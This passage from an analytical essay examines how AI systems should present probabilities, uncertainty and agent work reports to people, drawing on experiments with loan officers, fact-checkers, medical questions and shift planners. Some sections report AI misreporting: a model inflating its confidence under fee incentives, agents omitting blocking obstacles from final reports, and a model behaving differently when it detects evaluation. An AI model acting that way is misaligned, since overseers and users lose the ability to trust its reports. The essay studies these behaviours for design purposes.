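Coarsening can also backfire if she trusts herself too much. Suppose her impressions are 20% and 80% instead. With full probabilities she is still right 70% of the time, because a 90% from the AI outweighs an impression of 20%. The merged signal of 75% is too weak to do that, so she follows her own impression and is right only half the time. The real specialists showed some of this pattern. With the 50% signal, they tended to follow the AI when their own estimate of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and to overrule it otherwise.

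Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows what an imperfect reader has concluded on her own, some yes-or-no signal always beats full disclosure. Designers usually don't know this. For that case, Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cut-off is close to the point where someone with only the AI's probability would switch from denying to approving, provided that small shifts in the cut-off hardly change who follows the signal and that the people who follow it have typical cases.

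### Readers who know something the AI doesn't

The experiment was unusual in that the AI had seen everything in the application and the specialists' impressions added nothing to its prediction. This limits how far the result extends, because a person with useful knowledge of her own needs finer detail from the AI to combine with what she knows.

Suppose an officer interviews each applicant, and a bad interview is four times as likely for someone who will default as for someone who will repay. If the AI gave an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, a bad interview lowers that chance to 27%. If it gave 90%, the chance falls to 69%. An officer who sees these probabilities correctly denies the first applicant and approves the second. With only a yes-or-no signal, she knows just that their average chance was 75%. A bad interview lowers that to 43%, so she denies both.

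*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no benefit or harm from coarsening the AI's probability in a task of this kind. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, using web searches and a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were still right 62% of the time, so they added information the AI didn't have. In the second stage of the study, with 2,000 participants, accuracy was 68.9% without the AI, 72.3% with the full probability and 72.5% with a three-level signal, which carried at most 1.6 bits.

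These participants also underused the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate by following it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to participants' overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. So readers' mistakes alone don't make it worthwhile to replace a probability with a coarser signal.

Their method tests whether merging messages helps by plotting accuracy against the probability a message implies. It assumes that accuracy depends only on that probability. The averaging officer is right 50% of the time when she sees 60% and 90% of the time when she sees 90%, an average of 70%. If she sees a merged message of 75% instead, she is right 75% of the time, so merging helps. The fact-checkers were right about 73% of the time at a probability of 24%, 64% at 57% and 79% at 81%. Mixing low and high cases into a message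 that implied 57% would have reduced their accuracy to about 64%. Full disclosure is best when this curve of accuracy against probability is convex, as it was for the fact-checkers.

The two studies differ in more than the readers' knowledge. The loan specialists were professionals who saw a "yes" or "no", while the fact-checkers were members of the public whose coarse signals were still numbers (24%, 57% or 81%). Dreyfuss and Hoong also point out that the test's assumption doesn't hold when the human and the AI rely on overlapping information, as they did with the loans.

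As models improve, more tasks may resemble the loan experiment, where people had nothing to add to the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best combination of human and AI would be only negligibly more accurate at their fact-checking task than the AI alone. When people have nothing to add, the most accurate design is to let the AI decide. In the loan experiment, that would have raised accuracy another 8 points above the best signal.

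### Withholding information from a rational reader

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that taking in information takes no effort. If it does take effort, as in models of rational inattention, a sender can sometimes improve even a rational reader's decisions by withholding some information. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a sender who wants the reader to decide well but disregards the effort this takes. They prove that full information is best for every decision if and only if there are just two possible states of the world.

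When there are three or more possible outcomes, a reader can focus on the wrong question, and a sender who removes one distinction may lead her to work harder on another. A loan has only two outcomes, repayment or default, so the only question is which one will happen. A reader may learn too little about that question, but she has no other to focus on, so this mechanism doesn't explain the specialists' results.

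Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out a case with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam on which each answer is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student may write any number from −1 to 1, and he loses the squared distance between his answer and the correct one. Learning takes effort equal to κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after. He will bother to tell two neighbouring messages apart if

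change in his answer ≥ √κ × distance between the two beliefs.

If the teacher reveals everything, what the student learns depends on κ. Being sure of "true" and being sure of "uncertain" are beliefs √2 apart, and the answer changes by 1 between them, so the distinction is worth learning only if κ is at most 1/2. Being sure of "true" and being sure of "false" are also √2 apart, but the answer changes by 2, so that distinction is worth learning up to κ = 2. When κ is between 1/2 and 2, the student learns whether each answer leans toward true or false but ignores whether it is uncertain.

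Suppose κ is 0.75 and the three answers are equally common. Given full information, the student writes 2/3 or −2/3 for every question, and his average squared error is 0.22. The teacher can reduce this error by labelling 17% of the true and false questions "uncertain", which Lipnowski and colleagues call downplaying. The "uncertain" message then represents a less extreme belief, so it takes less effort to tell apart from the others, but it still changes his answer by 1. He pays full attention, and his error falls to 0.11.

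When attention takes more effort, the teacher should exaggerate instead. For κ between 0.86 and 1.5, she labels every uncertain question "true" (or every one "false"), so only two messages remain. Between 1.5 and 2, she divides the uncertain questions between the two labels, and above 2 the student learns nothing.

The student scores better but is worse off overall. Counting effort as well as error, his total loss at κ = 0.75 rises from 0.39 to 0.48, so he would have preferred the full information. Whether the teacher is justified in withholding it depends on who bears the consequences of a wrong answer. A patient, for example, might reasonably want the doctor to work harder.

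In these models, people spend effort learning about the world from the available data. An AI's user may instead find the message itself hard to take in, and that can change the best design. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a model in which a sender who shares the reader's aims gives a plain recommendation when the right action is clear and full information in intermediate cases, which draws the reader's attention to the cases where it is most useful.

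### Advice that stops people from investigating

People often look into a case further after an AI has advised them. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who receives advice, chooses how much effort to put into finding out more, and then acts. They ask whether advice improves the final decision, without counting that effort. On average, advice never makes the decision worse when there are two possible states, whatever the payoffs, but it can when there are three.

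In their example, 30% of patients have a mild condition and gain 1 point from a treatment, 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful and lose 3 points, and 10% have a severe condition and gain 3 points. Finding out more takes effort, which subtracts 1 point for every 1.44 bits (one natural unit of information) learned.

Without AI, the doctor does best by investigating every patient to some extent. She treats 86% of the severe patients, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of those whom treatment would harm, for an average gain of 0.36 points per patient. With an AI alarm that always reports correctly whether a patient is severe, and nothing else, she treats every severe patient. Of the remaining patients, a third are mild and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment, so investigating them is no longer worth her effort and she treats none of them. Because she stops looking for the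 mild cases, the average gain falls to 0.30, leaving patients worse off on average. The doctor is better off, since the effort she saves is worth more than the loss from her worse decisions.

Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. With four states, they find another problem, attention dilution, in which advice shifts investigation away from high-stakes distinctions towards less important ones. They also prove that whenever some advice is harmful, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. An alarm that also identified the mild cases would make up for all the investigation it displaced.

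The fact-checking experiment gives some evidence of how large such effects are when there are only two states. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the reduced effort hurt accuracy little. They cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people with a more precise AI cut their effort by nearly 40%, enough that a less precise AI led to better results overall.

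### Who sets the cut-off?

A yes-or-no signal includes a judgement about which mistakes are worse. The 50% cut-off was right in the loan experiment because each kind of mistake cost 10 cents. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve applicants only when their chance of repayment is above 80%, so a "yes" for everyone above 50% would mislead its staff. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists which cut-off they would like, many chose one above 50%. The researchers suggest that the profession trains people to pick out clearly good applicants. Preferring a higher cut-off lowered the specialists' earnings in the experiment, but it might have been sensible at a real lender.

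The yes-or-no flag wasn't dishonest, because the specialists knew the cut-off, had information about how the AI performed, and could overrule it, as they often did. But a reader with different stakes still can't recover the probability from the flag. Letting readers set their own cut-off would fit the flag to their stakes, provided they set it well. Letting them open the full probability would also help, but it would bring back the errors that the flag was supposed to prevent. Where an organisation can state the costs of its mistakes, it seems better to calculate the cut-off from those costs and publish the calculation.

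A harder objection is that coarsening may improve accuracy simply by making people follow the AI more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a yes-or-no signal would be the best way to get people to follow the AI even in their fact-checking task, where full disclosure gave the best accuracy. With the loans, following the AI more also improved accuracy because the specialists had nothing to add. But lenders keep people in charge of mortgages partly for legal reasons and partly to catch what the software missed. A signal that makes marginal cases look stronger would make such errors harder to catch. Before coarsening a signal, designers should therefore check whether people are ever right when they disagree with the AI.

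A sender with its own interests can also benefit from merging probability levels. Suppose a rational officer relies on the AI alone to judge the same four groups of applicants. If she sees the full probabilities, she approves the groups with a 60% or 90% chance of repaying, which make up half the applicants. A vendor that earns a commission on every loan could set the cut-off for "yes" at 20% and tell her so. "Yes" then covers the 40%, 60% and 90% groups, who repay 63% of the time on average, so she approves all three. Approvals rise from 50% to 75% of applicants and her accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, even though every message is true.

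### An AI that gains from being trusted

The sender may also misreport. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one of the two. The user can instead do the task herself, which always works but takes effort that she minds more than the fee. If success gains her 10 points, doing the task herself loses her 5 and the fee loses her 1, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is, and she sees how well it does only when she delegates.

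They prove that the two-period version of the game has no equilibrium in which a strategic agent always tells the truth. If the user expected the agent to be truthful, she would put any failure down to bad luck, because even tasks with a high chance of success sometimes fail. An agent facing a hard task would then gain by falsely reporting high confidence, since it could collect the fee without hurting its reputation for honesty.

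An agent that expects to fail may also report low confidence more often than it should, because the user will then do the task herself and see no failure. This happens only if the user believes honest agents are a minority. An agent that cares mostly about the current fee always overstates its confidence.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position. They told it its true chance of success each time, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. If those made up half of all tasks, and it reported high confidence on all the easy ones too, 36% of its high-confidence reports would be about tasks it expected to fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentives made its reports less calibrated and less informative.

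By their calculation, this behaviour destroys 68% of what users would otherwise gain from delegating. A user who knew how the model reports could recover less than a third of that loss by discounting its reports. She could not recover the rest, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. If all agents were strategic, delegating would benefit users only if more than 64% of the agents were able.

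The experiment shows that a model with accurate information about itself can still give misleading reports. It doesn't show how often ordinary assistants inflate their confidence, because it gave the model an incentive to get hired. Training that scores a model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but later training that rewards winning more work could teach the model to inflate its confidence again.

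## Medical answers with uncertainty marked at three levels of detail

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine can also open its sources or search the web, whereas the loan specialists had only the application and the AI. Displaying uncertainty may change how much people use those other sources. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 192 US residents who did not work in medicine, nearly all of them graduates.

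The participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether American regulators have approved spironolactone for acne (they haven't). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote an answer to each in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could click on its sources or search Google on the same page. One group of 48 saw only the text. Three other groups of 48 also saw a measure of uncertainty, which one group saw for the whole answer, another for each step in the reasoning, and the third for each word.

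### Three ways to score one answer

For the answer-level score, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage. A red bar under the text showed the result.

For the step-level scores, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, then gave each a percentage. Participants saw these in a diagram that linked the arguments to the claim. The claim's score depended partly on the arguments.

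The word-level scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to each word fragment as it wrote. For a word with n fragments, the uncertainty is

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A word made of three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an uncertainty score of 0.29. Darker red shading meant more uncertainty, and participants could hide the shading below a threshold they chose.

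This last score measures uncertainty about wording, which may not reflect uncertainty about the facts. If "typically" and "usually" would both fit a sentence, each gets a low probability, even though the choice makes no difference to a patient. And once an answer includes a false claim, the words that elaborate on it can get high probabilities.

### What the marking changed

Asterisks show statistically significant differences from the group with no marking.

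| | No marking | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

Word-level marking multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by 1.62, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. One possible reason is that readers take unmarked words as verified. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns of this risk, but Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test whether it explains their result.

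Answer-level marking lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.23 standard deviations, and step-level marking lowered it by 0.40. Confidence in the AI's answers didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Step-level marking also reduced outside checking. Participants clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marking (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (odds ratio 0.81). They were more likely to say they had relied on the AI. With step-level marking, they searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%). The link figures are less reliable, because the paper elsewhere gives click rates of 20% for wrong answers and 12% for right ones, which can't average 32%.

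None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been too overconfident to help, but the answer-level bar doesn't fit that explanation very well. The bar showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% uncertainty for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. A reader who rejected every answer above 50% would have judged five of these seven correctly. The score therefore contained usable information, though seven questions are too few to tell how good it is in general.

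Participants may not have known how to use the uncertainty information. Some complained that they couldn't tell where the percentages came from. The text was worded confidently even when the marked uncertainty was high. For example, the statement that spironolactone "is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne" appeared above a bar showing 55% uncertainty. The best clue that the statement might be wrong was a title in the list of sources, "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means that regulators haven't approved a drug for that use.

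### More bits and less checking

The spironolactone answer has about 130 words. Marking each one as doubtful or not could convey up to about 130 bits, while a percentage rounded to a whole number conveys at most 6.7. To make a decision, the reader only needs to know whether the AI's answer is right, which is 1 bit. Much of the extra detail in the word-level display was about the model's choice of words and had little bearing on whether the answer was right.

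Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank these displays, because nobody could work out either the bar or the shading from the other. It does imply that none of them can hurt an ideal reader if everything else she learns stays the same. That condition didn't hold in the experiment, because people who saw the diagram opened fewer sources.

Suppose half of an AI's answers are wrong, and a reader who searches the web on every question is right 80% of the time. A label reads "doubtful" for 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If she stops searching because of the label and follows it instead, she is right 70% of the time.

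Now suppose she has time to search on only half of the questions. Without the label, she picks them at random and accepts the AI's answers to the rest. She is right on 80% of the questions she searches and 50% of the others, or 65% overall. With the label, she can search on the doubtful half and accept the AI's other answers, 70% of which are right, so her overall accuracy rises to 75%. The label therefore raises her accuracy by 10 points if she uses it to choose what to search, but lowers it by 10 if she uses it instead of searching.

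As in Chen and colleagues' model, stopping without a search can be rational. If she minds the effort of a search as much as losing 15 points of accuracy, a search is worthwhile when it adds 30 points, as it does without the label, but not when it adds only 10, as it does with the label. Their guarantee for decisions with two possible states doesn't apply here, because people in their model can investigate to any degree, while she can only search or not search.

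A distortion measure that compares only the display with the model's beliefs would miss this effect. Regret can include it, but only if designers measure the reader's final decisions when she is free to look elsewhere.

### Was it the level of detail?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each level had its own scoring method and its own display. The researchers argue that real systems differ in the same way, and they reviewed the scores to remove obvious conflicts between levels. But one participant who saw the diagram said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". This suggests the layout of the arguments, rather than their percentages, may have reduced checking. A group that saw the diagram without percentages would have helped to settle this.

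The finding that word-level marking increased agreement is the least secure of the main results. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on about ten outcomes, so one or two comparisons could be expected to reach significance by chance, and no other result supports this one. The reduction in checking has more support because it appears in both the click records and participants' own accounts.

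The null result on accuracy also doesn't rule out a small gain. With 48 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 4-point gain like the loan specialists'. The questions were hard for lay readers, and some of the AI's links were broken. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident but got only half of the answers right. Marking uncertainty can't improve decisions much if people can't successfully check what it prompts them to check.

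### Shift planners and uncertainty bands

Hospital staff had a similar drop in confidence on a task they knew well. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a German hospital. The tool forecast patients' care needs and staff absences for the next 30 days. Everyone used two versions, one with a plain forecast line and one with a shaded band around the line. The band was wider on days when the forecast was less certain.

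The staff's average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. They were about equally good at finding the days that needed a change in staffing, with scores of 0.96 and 0.94, where 1 means picking all the right days and no others. But when the researchers asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, the scores were only 0.31 and 0.38. Many people looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained it.

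The lower confidence seems to have come at least partly from confusion, though it could be a good result if the forecasts really were uncertain. Confidence had no significant relationship to performance. One planner asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning for spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict, and Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting suggestions like that in the display. Confidence rose back to 4.44 with a third version, which also showed how past forecasts had turned out, but the difference from the band alone wasn't significant. This version always came last, so practice may have helped too.

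The same study measured where people looked when the tool recommended changes to the shift plan. Adding a short reason to each recommendation increased the share of time they spent looking at the advice from 19% to 24% and reduced the share spent on the plan from 71% to 64%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six recommendations either way. Like the diagram in the medical experiment, the reasons seem to have replaced some checking. The study had only 16 participants and didn't measure whether accepting the advice was right, so it can't show whether this did any harm.

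### When showing uncertainty helps

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people learned to use an AI's confidence score effectively. The 200 participants watched moving dots, saw which colour the AI chose as more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common and the AI was right half the time, so only the confidence score could help. After each of the 50 rounds, participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

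With a standard confidence score, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. They learned almost as well when the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident, ending at 87% and 88%. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they reached only 69%. Li and Steyvers did not test a group without a score, but such a group could only have guessed, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

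The medical participants had only eight questions and got no such feedback, so they were at roughly the stage where participants in the dot task were still at 62%. The dot task also made learning unusually easy, since someone who used the score perfectly could have been right 97% of the time and there was nothing else to consider.

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to predict things such as whether a student would pass a course. People who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and their confidence tracked their accuracy better. These participants, too, got feedback after every decision. The researchers had also used the known answers to check that the uncertainty estimates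 were good, which a system in real use can't do for new cases. In a second experiment with 600 people, showing a range of probabilities worked no better than showing a single one.

However, more accurate scores don't always help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked factual sentences with an AI whose confidence was fairly well calibrated. On 280 sentences where that confidence was low, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from sources raised this to 73.3%. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence brought no significant gain, because people became less accurate than they were alone when the verdict was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a later round, after the checkers had more practice, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence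 made them less accurate than working alone.

A confidence score can also make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), a study with 1,364 participants, people who saw a model's answer and its confidence were right 69.9% of the time and 85% confident on average, compared with 69.0% and 78% for those who saw only the answer. In the medical experiment, confidence fell instead. This may be because a high confidence score reassures people, while a bar showing 55% uncertainty unsettles them.

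General warnings have a similar limitation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, found that informing people about the risks of AI health answers reduced their trust in the answers but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on them.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that groups the doubtful parts of a long answer into a ranked list of things to check, with an explanation and possible responses for each. In a test where 18 people could check only a limited amount, they checked more efficiently with the tool than with plain confidence marks, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, and the test doesn't show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested responses made the difference.

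## Short and long reports on an agent's work

The chatbot's answer about spironolactone was about 130 words long, so a reader with some patience could finish it. An AI agent, which carries out a task by running commands and editing files, may work for hours and leave a log of thousands of lines. The person who set the task usually reads only the agent's final report. This report has to cover what happened as well as what the agent believes, and it might leave out a plain fact, such as the agent's failure to find a file.

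### Obstacles that drop out of the report

OpenAI tested two new models for such omissions before releasing them in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

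OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from two months earlier, had sections on deception in coding and on a broken search tool. "Deception" is the right word if an agent leaves out an obstacle to look successful. But an agent could also leave it out because it had to fit hours of work into a few sentences and misjudged what mattered. The reader misses the same information either way, but a longer report would help only in the second case. Since instructions helped so much, the models could evidently identify many of the obstacles and report them when told to. A company that runs the same models in its own software may need to write similar instructions.

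The tests may understate how much a model omits in ordinary use, because it may report more carefully when it knows it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation.

Omissions also make honest reports less useful. Suppose 20 of every 100 runs hit an obstacle and the agent fails to report a quarter of them. The reader gets 85 clean reports, meaning reports that mention no obstacle, and 5 of them (5.9%) hide one. If checking the log costs her $10 and always finds the obstacle, and missing one costs her $150, she should check only when the chance of an obstacle is above 6.7%, so she can accept the clean reports. If the agent instead omits half of the obstacles, 10 of 90 clean reports (11.1%) hide one. She should now check all 90, including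 the 80 honest ones, and her loss per hundred runs rises from $750 in missed obstacles to $900 in checking.

Even an agent that hides nothing has to decide what to put first, and current models are not very good at this. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

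### When the longer report wins

Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database overnight, and in the morning an engineer reads its report to decide whether to switch over. Five things went wrong. The worst was that the agent couldn't find the backup file, so nobody could undo the switch.

Let v be the decision value of a caveat, meaning how much the engineer's expected loss falls if she knows about it. Let a be the probability that she takes it in from a short report, and a′ the probability that she takes it in from a longer one. Taking it in means reading it, understanding it and still having it in mind when she decides. If the values simply add up, the longer report is better when

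Σ a′v (added caveats) > c × t + Σ (a − a′)v (original caveats),

where t is the extra reading time and c is the cost of a minute of her time. The left side is what she gains from the added caveats. The right side is the reading cost plus the loss from dilution, which occurs because she is less likely to take in the main caveat when others surround it.

Suppose the five caveats together could save her 100 points, 60 of them from the caveat about the missing backup. A report that mentions only the backup, which she takes in with probability 0.95, saves 57 points on average. If she takes in each caveat in the long report with the same probability a′, that report saves 100a′ points on average. Ignoring reading time, the long report therefore saves more only if a′ is above 0.57. At exactly 0.57, the four added caveats gain 22.8 points, and her lower chance of taking in the backup caveat loses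 the same amount.

This threshold is the main caveat's share of the total value multiplied by 0.95. If the backup caveat accounted for 90% of the value, the engineer would have to take in each item with probability above 0.86 for the long report to be better. If all five caveats were equally valuable, the threshold would be 0.19.

Layout can lower the threshold a lot. Suppose the agent puts the caveat about the backup in the first line of the long report, and the engineer takes it in 85% of the time. That saves 51 points, so the other four caveats need to contribute only 6 of their 40 points, which means she has to take in each of them just 15% of the time.

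The best report may also be somewhere between the shortest and the longest. Suppose the other four caveats are worth 20, 10, 6 and 4 points, the agent adds them in that order, and each addition lowers the engineer's chance of taking in every item by 10 percentage points:

| Caveats in the report | Value covered | Chance of taking in each | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% | 57.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 85% | 68.0 |
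| 3 | 90 | 75% | 67.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 65% | 62.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 55% | 55.0 |

The full list does slightly worse than the single caveat, but two caveats do much better than either. Another caveat is worth adding as long as the covered value grows by a larger factor than absorption shrinks.

All of this assumes the agent knows which caveat is most important. If it picks the right one only 70% of the time and otherwise names one of the other four at random, the one-caveat report saves about 43 points instead of 57, so the long report is better above 0.43. At 50%, the threshold falls to 0.33. An agent that is poor at picking key findings should therefore write longer reports, because the reader can do some of the ranking.

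The values of separate caveats can't always be added together, either. Sometimes any one caveat would be enough to make the engineer postpone the switch, so a list of five gives her five chances to notice a reason. If she takes in each independently, the long report beats the short one once a′ is above 0.45. Other caveats matter only in combination. A missing backup does little harm while the old database still exists, but it could be ruinous if the agent has also scheduled that database for deletion. Mentioning just one of these facts may achieve nothing, and if the engineer takes in each independently with probability 0.6, she takes in both only 36% of the time.

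### Stakes, expertise and reversibility

At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a 240-word report takes about a minute and a 40-word report about ten seconds. If the engineer's time costs $90 an hour, the extra 50 seconds cost about $1.25. When the five caveats together could save L dollars, the threshold for the long report becomes

0.57 + 1.25/L.

The threshold is 0.70 when $10 is at stake and 0.58 when $100 is. Below about $3, the long report can't be better than the short one, even with a perfect reader. Above a few hundred dollars, reading time hardly matters, but the threshold never falls below 0.57, because higher stakes increase the loss from dilution as fast as they increase the gain from the added caveats.

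Higher stakes could still help by making the engineer read more carefully, though Dean and Neligh's experiments with red and blue balls suggest the effect would be small.

A caveat is worth less to an expert who would probably check for the problem anyway. If the engineer would look for the backup herself four times out of five, telling her that it is missing is worth only 12 points, and the best one-caveat report mentions the 20-point problem instead. A caveat is also worth less if the problem can be fixed later. If she could repair everything except the missing backup later, at a tenth of the loss, the other four caveats would together be worth only 4 points.

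| Case | Value of the five caveats | Long report wins above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 0.57 |
| Expert who usually checks the backup | 12, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 0.37 |
| Everything but the backup is repairable | 60, 2, 1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.89 |

The expert should get the longer list, because the most obvious problem is the one she least needs to hear about. She probably also takes in more of each technical item. The engineer who can repair the small problems later should get a single line about the problem she can't repair. If she could easily undo the whole switch, all five values would shrink by the same proportion. The threshold before counting reading time would stay at 0.57, but reading time would count ten times as much relative to those values.

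A novice may get no value from some caveats, however carefully she reads them. For example, a manager who doesn't know what a skipped test implies can't use a note about one to decide anything. "Don't switch until someone finds the backup" is more useful to her than a description of the failed search for it. Explanations that help her may get in an expert's way. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites research on this "expertise-reversal effect", in which instruction that helps novices becomes redundant or even counterproductive for people who know more.

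### What experiments on length have found

The thresholds depend on how much readers take in, which nobody can derive from theory. The existing experiments mostly test explanations of a single answer rather than reports on hours of work, and they provide little evidence that more text leads to better decisions.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation. If the same thing happens with agents, a long account of everything that went well could make a reader too confident in work that she should check.

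*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions as well as confidence. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only these, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

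The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Timing started only after the explanation had finished appearing, word by word, so the extra time doesn't include most of the reading.

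The three kinds of explanation had similar word counts, so the experiment compared some text with none, not longer text with shorter. It could also have missed a difference in accuracy of 2 or 3 points. Still, the explanations only gave reasons for a prediction that participants could already see, and text like this seems easy to cut. A line about a missing file is different, because it gives the reader a fact she didn't have. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers benefited from quotations they could examine, but not from the AI's verdict and confidence.

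The closest match to the worked example is an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, in which Friedman and colleagues varied the length of a language model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the error most accurately with medium-length explanations. Short ones may give readers too little to check, while in long ones the faulty step is easier to overlook.

Wang and colleagues analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that ChatGPT and Gemini users shared between July and October 2025. They looked for signs that a user was struggling, such as repeating a request or asking for clarification after a misunderstanding. Response length had no fixed relationship with these signs. In short responses, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but the association weakened as responses got longer. The pattern appeared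 in both the money and health conversations.

They propose giving each response a "complexity budget", so that text which is demanding in one way should be easier in others. An agent might then use precise technical terms in a three-line summary but plainer, more repetitive wording in a three-page report. Users also struggled more when comparing options, doing research or asking for personalised analysis than when looking up a fact.

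These are correlations, and harder questions may simply get longer answers. The measure also counts only the difficulties that users noticed. An engineer who skims past the missing backup won't ask for clarification, so her conversation would look like a success. To estimate a′ directly, a developer could plant an obstacle in an agent's task, let people read the report and make a decision, and then ask whether they knew about the obstacle. OpenAI's tests measure only whether the agent mentions it. If an agent mentions 90% of obstacles and readers take in 60% of those, readers learn about only 54% of the obstacles.

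### Choosing sentences by the decision

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, tried to summarise text in a way that preserves the decision it leads to, whereas ordinary summarisation programs are designed to preserve its main content. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's future rating from its early reviews. Their program then selected sentences from those reviews that led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full set.

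It also aimed to select sentences that did not repeat one another, and to keep the model's predictions from each sentence on its own spread out in the same way as in the full text. If some reviews pointed to a high rating and others to a low one, the summary should contain both kinds. People guessing which of two restaurants would later get the better rating beat chance with these summaries but not with those from the other methods tested.

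The same method, applied to an agent's log, would search for the few lines that lead to the same decision as the whole log, whether that is to switch over, wait or rerun the job. This is close to using regret as the distortion. It differs from the SelfReflect score, which compares predictions about a model's next answer and has no term for length.

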